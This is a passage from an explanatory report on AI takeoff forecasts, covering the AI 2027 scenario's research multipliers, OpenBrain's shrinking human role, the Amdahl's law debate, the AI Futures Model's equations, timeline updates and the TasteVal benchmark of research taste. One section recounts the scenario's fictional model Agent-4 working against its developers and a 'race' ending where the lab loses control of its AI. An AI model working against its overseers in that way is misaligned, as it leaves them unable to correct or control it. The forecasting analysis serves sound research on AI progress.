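The evidence for these numbers is thin. The 2.5 comes from asking eight friends of the authors, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced to 2.5 because real labs already employ some of the best people.

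Another method, listing each way AI could help and multiplying the gains, gave a multiplier of 417. The forecasters rejected this as too high, though they had used a similar list to get the multiplier of 5. A third method, based on a survey of five people who had worked at leading labs, gave 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5.

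Without the factor of 2.5 for ability, Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate would be about 10, close to Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8 for AI workers of average ability. The two forecasts differ much more about what happens afterward.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on research taste to get from 25 to 250. The friends they surveyed thought that a lab whose staff all had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had median taste. Two more jumps of that size would make progress about ten times as fast. This extrapolates from differences between human colleagues to AI far better than any of them, and it assumes that returns to taste do not level off just above the best human.

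Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch were more cautious. Three of them estimated that the middle step would take people only 11.5 years but would still take a year with AI. Their medians imply that AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 12 on average, compared with about 64 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

### OpenBrain's staff, month by month

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain has the security of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees in early 2026. With its AI's help, it makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than people would alone. The scenario compares this AI to a "scatterbrained employee" who does well under careful management.

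In AI 2027, a newer model called Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments by January 2027. It triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists, so people still decide what to study. Every researcher at the company now in effect manages a team of AIs.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. The company keeps its human engineers because they have the skills to manage these teams. One of those skills is research taste, which is harder to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. The new workforce makes algorithmic progress four times as fast, a slightly smaller speedup than in the forecast.

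If OpenBrain still had 3,000 employees and all of them managed AI coders, each would receive roughly 500 days' worth of a top coder's work every day, which is more code than anyone could read. In April, people already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, and they rely on Agent-2 to help them supervise it.

In May, the US government requires security clearances for anyone working on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees sympathetic to AI safety. Because so much of the work is automated, losing them is "only somewhat costly". The marginal product of a typical employee has fallen sharply, even though total output is rising faster than ever.

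In AI 2027, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute by June. Some slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them, which gives them a negative marginal product. The best researchers still help with planning and research taste, but the AIs often reply that they tested an idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers work longer and longer hours, in shifts around the clock, because they know their labor will matter for only a few more months.

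The story also describes jobs and pay outside the research teams.

| Scenario date | Hiring, jobs and pay |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. People who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal. |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves solving long tasks, to provide training data. |
| July 2027 | Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped. Consultants who help businesses adopt AI are in greater demand than ever. |
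| October 2027 | AI does 25 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by 1 percentage point in a year. |
| 2028, in one ending | Displaced workers take jobs with very high salaries and company shares, building factories under AI direction. |

Programmer hiring collapses after OpenBrain releases a cheaper model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Employment in the wider economy changes much less at first. By October 2027, AI has also created some new jobs, and unemployment is still within its historical range.

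People become important again where the lab cannot trust its AI. In the fall of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The company's secure project has only about ten experienced alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Copies of Agent-3 can quickly run experiments for them but cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good, so human judgment limits the pace of this work.

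The two endings of *AI 2027* show OpenBrain dealing with this shortage differently. In the "race" ending, the company continues with Agent-4 and eventually loses control of its AI. In the "slowdown" ending, it brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise fivefold, and switches to a model whose reasoning people can follow. That model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The company thus accepts slower progress so that people can still supervise the AI, a choice that Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out.

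AI 2027 describes its story from 2027 onward as much less certain than the earlier part. It says AI could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth as long to five times as long as the scenario depicts to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. At the slowest pace, people would spend years as managers instead of months, and training them for that job would make far more sense.

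### Managers in other scenarios

People could manage AI workers even without an intelligence explosion. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In one passage, game developers each manage several coding agents by late 2025, and accountants use AI agents every day to reconcile financial statements. Yet AI companies are running short of high-quality training data and fear a slowdown. People in this passage manage AI because it is useful but unreliable, and the role could last much longer than in *AI 2027*.

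In a scenario from the investment research firm Citrini, AI replaces people sooner. Desmarais (2026) describes it as a fictional memo from June 2028 by Citrini's chief executive, James Van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. In the memo, companies begin laying off skilled workers in 2026 because AI has made them obsolete. Higher unemployment then reduces consumer spending, which can lead to further layoffs. The scenario covers the wider economy, with layoffs as the main effect of AI, whereas in *AI 2027* the largest changes in 2027 happen inside one lab.

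The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Government limits hold back AI progress, rather than a shortage of researchers or research taste. Despite the delay, only 8 percent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, so hiring data cannot test it as they can test *AI 2027*.

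### The Amdahl's law objection

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a critic challenged its multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The forecast fits more than a century of human research into about a year. The critic argued that this would require AI to speed up nearly every part of AI research. Besides running experiments, labs collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. If ten activities that together make up 1 percent of the work did not speed up, research could go at most 100 times as fast, far short of the forecast's multiplier of 2,000.

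Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that AI can choose better experiments as well as save time. Suppose that choosing experiments and carrying them out each take half of researchers' time. If AI makes the choice instantly, research only doubles in speed. But if the chosen experiments are also four times as informative, research becomes eight times as fast, even though each experiment takes as long to carry out as before.

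The critic found this too simple, because better experiments cannot make up for every slow activity. Better experiments also require research taste, which AI will probably acquire late. The lack of taste matters most for the superhuman coder, whose multiplier has to come mainly from faster coding.

For the later milestones, a commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* gave a stronger reply, arguing that a superhuman AI researcher must by definition be at least as good as the best people at any task that would otherwise hold up research, and 30 times as fast. Even if it did the ten slow activities no better than people, that speed would raise the limit in the critic's example from 100 to 3,000. The critic then agreed that the Amdahl's law argument had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

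Under this reply, the multipliers still hold, but the milestones are harder to reach. If one difficult task keeps AI from qualifying as a superhuman researcher, the first step could take people ten years instead of four. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, the step would last about a year. If the multiplier stayed at 5 until AI mastered the last task, the step would last two years. During that time, people who were good at the remaining task would be very valuable to the lab.

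Limited compute is a more serious problem for the high multipliers, as the commenter also pointed out. If a fixed stock of chips limited progress to 30 times the human-only pace, even with much better research taste, the 95 human-only years in the last step would take more than three years, and the whole takeoff would take a little over four years instead of ten months. The commenter thought better taste and flawless execution could make experiments more than 100 times as useful, but he still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high. He also thought its human-only times were somewhat too long, so the two errors would partly cancel out.

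The critic also objected that *AI 2027* reaches its dates by something much like planning, and that large projects usually take longer than planners expect. Appealing to the definitions cannot resolve this objection. One of the scenario's authors called it a reasonable criticism of their forecast of when AI would arrive.

### How the forecast has held up

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuition and is highly uncertain. They argued that intuition is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. By then they had replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which represents coding and research taste separately and lets compute grow. Lifland told AXRP that his median is now two years from an AI that can replace a lab's coders to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of more than about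 ten.

In a November 2025 note, the *AI 2027* team explained that the title refers to the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, as they saw it at publication. Their median dates were somewhat later, so events can run behind the scenario without contradicting the team's full forecast.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the scenario. At 75 percent, AI could replace a lab's coders in mid-2027. The scenario's largest error was in how much public attention AI would attract. Among the measures of AI progress, the uplift AI gives to software research lagged furthest behind, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start of the story.

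The grade reflects AI's abilities more than it reflects what has happened to people at the labs. An overall pace of 70 to 90 percent is compatible with a long delay in the change from coder to manager, because that change depends on uplift, the measure that lagged most. The predictions about OpenBrain's managers start in January 2027, so none was due at the time of grading. The turmoil in junior programmers' jobs and the high pay for people who manage AI teams come earlier, in late 2026, so they are the first labor predictions in the story that can be tested against hiring and pay data.

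## Coders replaced before researchers: the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 to replace the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, starts from the present and calculates the speed-up from equations. In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself without them. The same equations apply to all three stages, and AI's coding and research taste improve together.

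### From coding labor to research progress

The model divides coding into many tasks, some much harder for AI than others. As effective compute grows, the share of tasks AI can do follows an S-curve. The labor on each task is

G = H + ηK

where H is human labor, K is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and η is the amount of labor each unit of that compute supplies. η is zero until AI can do the task and keeps rising afterward, because AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. The lab divides its engineers and AI coders among the tasks to get the most coding done.

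The model combines the tasks into one figure for coding labor using an elasticity of substitution σ of one-third. This is half the value Davidson used for research tasks, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the total more strongly than in his model. With unlimited AI labor, automating half of the tasks multiplies coding labor by at most 2.8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by at most 8.

The parallel-labor penalty λ, about 0.5, then reduces this figure to its square root. The last step joins coding labor L with experiment compute C to give experiment throughput, the rate at which the lab runs useful experiments:

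X = [α C^(ζρ) + (1−α) L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

α is the weight on compute, and ζ, about 0.65, reflects diminishing returns to compute. The median value of ρ is −0.155, so σ is about 0.87, and labor and compute are slight complements. This ρ falls within the range Davidson considers plausible.

The table shows the effect of more coding labor when experiment compute stays fixed. The weights are set equal here for illustration.

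| Coding labor | After the parallel-labor penalty | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 32 times | 5.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 88 times |

The ceiling on research speed with unlimited coding labor depends heavily on the weights. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for this ceiling is 2 to 201 times the usual speed.

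The model multiplies throughput by the lab's research taste to get research effort, which drives software efficiency through the usual growth equation. In the model, the lab splits its chips in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders. A real lab could move chips to experiments once it had more coding labor than it could use, so the model may overstate the bottleneck somewhat.

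### A workforce that grows on a set path

The forecasters set the growth of the human workforce in advance, as Davidson did, so automation does not change how many people the lab hires. The AI Futures Project expects growth in staff and compute to slow eventually, as labs reach limits on recruiting, chip production, investment and energy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) likewise expect slower growth in human labor and training compute to slow progress, before counting any help from AI.

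Until AI can do every coding task, coding labor depends heavily on the number of engineers. If AI labor is plentiful and people do only the remaining tasks, doubling the engineers doubles coding labor, however many tasks AI has automated. But research speeds up by only about 20 percent in the example above, because of the parallel-labor penalty and because experiment compute is fixed. Slower hiring would therefore delay the Automated Coder, but probably not by much compared with the uncertainty about AI itself.

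### What people do after AI takes over coding

In the AI Futures Model, people still contribute research taste once AI can do the coding. Taste here includes setting research directions. AI's judgment replaces that of every researcher with worse taste. The lab's overall taste is the average across its research positions, so adding researchers of average taste does not raise it.

In the model, the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median researcher's research taste. By the time AI matches the median, the lab's average taste has risen only about 12 percent, because the better half of the staff still use their own judgment. When AI matches the best researcher in a thousand, the average is about 3.4 times its original level. Most of the gain therefore comes late in this stage, as AI overtakes the better researchers.

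The length of the stage depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's taste is when it takes over coding, and how quickly that taste improves. The model leaves out the possibility that people and AI make better choices together than either would alone. A researcher with worse taste than AI might still notice a mistake that every copy of the AI makes. If so, people would remain useful for longer than the model implies.

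The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. From then on, more coding labor helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce, and a fast takeoff usually depends on taste. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. With compute fixed, m replaces λ in the usual condition for an explosion, so better taste alone sustains an explosion if m exceeds β. Under Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the chance of such a taste-only explosion was 38 percent.

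### A milestone defined by a hypothetical layoff

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so a company could reach the milestone without laying off any engineers.

The milestone compares AI alone with people alone, but a lab deciding whether to keep its engineers would compare AI alone with people and AI together. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that in the model's median case, coding uplift at the milestone is 32, meaning that people and AI together supply 32 times as much coding labor as people alone. AI alone only has to match people alone to meet the definition, so if the lab then dismissed its engineers, its coding labor could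 be anywhere from 1 to 32 times what people used to supply. The engineers would add nothing if coding labor stayed at 32 times that level, and would be more valuable than ever if it fell to 1.

Engineers would plausibly still contribute because of how the model combines tasks. AI alone supplies no coding labor if it cannot do some of the tasks at all, so the milestone requires AI that can do every task. The tasks it does worst then limit its output most, and engineers could concentrate on those.

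The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone involves a similar choice with a higher bar. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

OpenAI has asked its researchers a milder version of the question. According to *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. At the Automated Coder milestone, researchers would give up all of their coding staff rather than work without AI.

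### Extrapolating uplift minus 1

The original version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does, so in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, and they now prefer it.

An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so uplift minus 1 measures AI's contribution. They assume that this contribution grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time, the wait is

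d × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028 if the count starts in mid-August 2026.

Kokotajlo chose 20 instead of the full model's 32 because the model doesn't account for the fact that AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks. The present uplift is much harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey.

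| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Choosing 20 instead of 32 changes the date by less than four months, and this low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons. But uncertainty about present uplift changes the date by more than two and a half years.

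In the full model, AI's contribution also doubles faster as it approaches the milestone, and AI speeds up its own development, but slower growth in compute and staff delays progress. The forecasters added a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

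### Forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

When the model first came out, the AI Futures Project's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than with the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The dates have since moved earlier.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
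|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mostly from faster progress in coding. METR's revised tests and newly evaluated models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The AI Futures Project also cited the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

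The August forecasts changed less than the methods behind them. Kokotajlo's overall median was still six months earlier than his simple uplift calculation, partly because he made it a month earlier to reflect how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. The forecasters clarified that their dates assume AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown could delay the milestones without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

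### The November 2026 update

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts much more sharply. They all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the team's shortest timelines, had given a 50 percent chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also do the coding, so the new forecast implies an Automated Coder by the end of 2027.

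The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance.

To speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, AI would have to raise individual workers' productivity by a much larger factor. In the earlier example with equal weights, this speed-up would require about nine times the coding labor if AI contributed only through coding, and more if part of overall progress came from hardware.

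The forecasters used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
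| Davidson's toy model, if a software explosion occurs | Sometime in 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from runs in which AI had usually matched the median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later, because that pattern implies slower growth in AI's abilities. The February date is probably the least reliable in the table. It depends on a small minority of runs from a model that the same evidence had just contradicted, and the forecasters could not determine where the model had gone wrong. Most of the other dates also rest on data from one company, so their agreement only weakly supports a 2027 date.

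The new evidence challenges the change that made the December forecast so much later. The forecasters had come to doubt that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all the coding, but if METR is right, it does.

Other forecasts moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

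Tadepalli argues that experiment compute may explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, since a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would leave a 1.6-fold speed-up to explain if the pace of progress really has doubled.

Tadepalli's argument from staffing is stronger. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast to produce a 1.6-fold speed-up. With λ = 0.5, making researchers seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many of them, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to giving up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. The OpenAI researchers' answer of 40 percent implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.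 But they were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates AI's full effect.

### The long tail of slow takeoffs

The medians hide a wide range of outcomes. In August, the forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
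| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differed by about two years at the median but by 40 years at the 90th percentile. If AI does not take over coding within the next few years, growth in staff and compute will probably slow, and each further step will take longer.

The takeoff that follows could also be slow. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive within three. The model's own estimate for three years was 43 percent. Lifland raised it mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expected labs with abundant AI labor to turn to research that needs less compute. In some runs of the model,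 progress slows after AI has taken over research, and further gains have to wait for more chips.

Two changes in August lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. Lifland and colleagues added the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. In his own forecast, Halstead also assumed a 25 percent chance that unknown delays would stretch the takeoff to at least six months.

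Tadepalli suggests that takeoff could also stall because AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields. METR's findings about Anthropic are no evidence against this. People outside the labs could then keep their advantage in those fields for years after AI research no longer needs human researchers.

The effect on people at the labs depends on which stage is slow. If AI takes over coding but its research taste then improves slowly, the best human researchers could keep choosing experiments for years. If the delay comes after AI surpasses them, the lab will be waiting for chips, and hiring more researchers will not shorten the wait.

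## Unequal researchers: heavy-tailed productivity and research taste

Most takeoff models count researchers as if they were interchangeable. But the lab employees whom Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed for *AI 2027* typically thought that research would go about six times as fast if everyone were as good as the best person. If they are right, a head count leaves out much of what researchers contribute.

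A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. Height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth is, since some people have thousands of times the average. For researchers, people often run together three claims:

- Some researchers produce far more than others.
- Some choose experiments far better than others.
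- No number of weak researchers can replace a great one.

Great researchers may be replaceable even if output and taste are unequal. If one programmer writes ten times as much code as another, ten of the slower programmers can write the same amount. If a poor judge of experiments needs ten tries to find what a good judge finds in one, a lab with ten times the chips can make up the difference. Great researchers are irreplaceable only if something stronger is true, for example that weak researchers cannot do some tasks however many of them try.

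### Alec Radford and the first-year students

Tadepalli argues that some researchers are irreplaceable, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard growth equation treats research effort as a single number to which everyone adds. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

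The parallel-labor penalty raises the number of weaker researchers needed to match a stronger one, but that number stays finite. Suppose Radford's work is worth 1,000 times a student's. Without a penalty, 1,000 students match Radford. With λ = 0.5 applied to headcount but not to quality, it takes a million.

Tadepalli directs this criticism at Forethought's two models and the AI Futures Model because, by the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Forethought's models start with AI that can already replace any researcher at a lab, so they never rely on weak AI to do a strong researcher's job. But Davidson and Houlden also treat smarter AI as equivalent to more AI, and the Radford example casts doubt on that equivalence. The criticism applies more strongly to *GATE*, which converts money into research labor without distinguishing between researchers.

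The AI Futures Model partly avoids this problem because it multiplies the number of useful experiments by the staff's average taste. Suppose two labs have the same chips. One has an ordinary number of researchers, all with 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the other has unlimited students with a third of the median. The students' lab makes more progress only if unlimited labor raises experiment throughput more than 11-fold. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for this maximum increase runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, so either lab could come out ahead in the model.

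Tadepalli's own model applies the argument to AI but not to people. It assumes that no number of AI copies can do a task beyond AI's abilities, but that every person can do every task. It also measures human labor by head count, so enough students could still replace Radford. A fix would be to give each person their own set of feasible tasks. The few people who can do the hardest tasks would then be the bottleneck, and hiring anyone else would do little to relieve it.

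The argument is weakest where experiments give quick, reliable answers, because many poor guesses can then find what one good guess finds, if the lab has enough chips to test them all. When experiment compute is scarce, some number of poor guesses may still match one good guess, but the lab may not have the compute to test that many.

### How the AI Futures Model represents taste

The AI Futures Model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes taste is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5.

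This lognormal distribution of research taste is fairly equal, although lognormal distributions are formally heavy-tailed. The top 10 percent of researchers have about 20 percent of the total taste, and the top 1 percent have about 3 percent.

The model also averages taste across the lab's research positions, which limits how much one exceptional researcher can contribute. Adding a researcher with a taste of 3.7 to a typical staff of 1,000 raises the average by about 0.2 percent. If that person instead chose everyone's experiments, the lab's taste would rise 3.4-fold. Real labs fall between these cases, because their best researchers set directions that others follow. The forecasters considered replacing the average with another formula but ran out of time. The choice of formula greatly affects how much a top researcher is worth, and so whether very large pay offers make sense.

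AI does not face this limit in the model, because its copies can fill as many positions as needed.

AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations, which the forecasters call the slope, each time effective compute grows by a given factor. That factor appears to be about ten, although some descriptions of the model give the slope per doubling. Kokotajlo sets the slope at 3, and with his other settings three standard deviations amount to 1.9 doublings of taste. *TasteVal* converts his settings to one doubling for about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so 1.9 doublings correspond to about 15 points. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI now gains 15 points a year, and at the recent pace effective compute grows roughly tenfold in that time.

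The table shows the forecasters' median inputs and what they imply.

| Forecaster | Slope | Taste at the 99.9th percentile | Growth in AI's taste per year of progress | Time from median to 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 times | 18 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8 times | 16 months |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6 times | 14 months |
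| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 times | 12 months |

The times assume progress continues at the recent pace. They differ by only a few months, but the slope has a much larger effect later, when better taste speeds up the research that improves taste further.

For example, suppose that chips are fixed, software has to double 20 times before AI becomes superintelligent, and the next doubling takes two months. Taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The results below assume that only taste and β affect the pace.

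| Taste compared with difficulty | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| m is 0.1 below β | 7 percent longer | 7.0 years |
| m equals β | The same | 3.3 years |
| m is 0.1 above β | 7 percent shorter | 1.9 years |

If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in METR's simple model, a change of 0.1 in m corresponds to a change of about 0.6 in the slope. That is slightly less than the gap between Lifland's slope and Kokotajlo's. So two forecasters who agreed on everything else could disagree by years about the length of takeoff.

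The model also has to extrapolate far beyond the human range. By the same formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which slows growth at such levels, but no one can tell from human data whether ideas that much better exist.

### Where 3.7 comes from

The evidence for 3.7 is mostly opinion. The earlier survey for *AI 2027* gave a similar figure of 3.25. In another survey, with 12 responses, one standard deviation corresponded to about the same proportional gain in taste near the top of the range as across its upper half, which weakly supports the lognormal shape. Lifland raised his figure from 3.7 to 4 in August 2026 because of early results from P-Zero Research, which built *TasteVal*.

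Older research found large differences among scientists and programmers, though it measured output rather than taste. In 1926, Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one. By that rule, about 61 percent of authors write a single paper and 6 percent write ten or more. This distribution is far more unequal than the AI Futures Model's, but it includes people who left research early and gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one.

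The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that publication rates at several laboratories were roughly lognormal. He proposed that a paper requires success at a series of steps, such as finding a good problem and recognizing a result, so small advantages multiply. A researcher 50 percent better than a colleague at each of eight steps would produce about 26 times as many papers. If this is right, automation could reduce inequality among researchers. Once AI did six of the eight steps equally well for everyone, that advantage would fall to 2.25 times.

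The most famous figure for programmers comes from a 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman and colleagues, in which the slowest of 12 experienced programmers took up to 28 times as long to debug a program as the fastest. Lutz Prechelt showed in 1999 that this ratio compared people who had worked under different conditions, so it exaggerates the difference between individuals. By comparison, the AI Futures Model implies that the best of 12 researchers typically has about four times the research taste of the worst.

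None of these studies shows whether 3.7 is the right value, because debugging speed and number of papers may not reflect how well a researcher chooses experiments. A direct estimate would require many researchers to work on the same problems with the same compute.

### Racing experts with the same compute

*TasteVal* comes close to that design, though its purpose is to compare AI with people. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A person or AI, acting as the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI, the Coder, runs the experiments. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison.

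Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for AI to match.

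Taste is measured by how much compute it saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that an AI reaches in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Twenty AI models made six attempts at each task, except for two models that refused one of the tasks.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

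Final scores have risen more slowly. The leading models' improvement on a weak starting solution, relative to the expert's improvement, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but they haven't improved on it to the same degree. Both findings can be true because each further gain in score can take a lot of extra compute. But a frontier lab needs results that nobody has reached before, so the slower trend may matter more to it.

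Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the solutions that AI submitted. Neither these nor the human experts' solutions contained an invented component, meaning one absent from the existing literature. About 72 percent of the experts' solutions combined known methods, and 8 percent substantially changed one. The test therefore mostly rewards skill at adapting and combining existing methods, which is useful but is not what made Radford's work famous.

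The experts were still more careful about chance variation than Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

### Predicting results and working without a score

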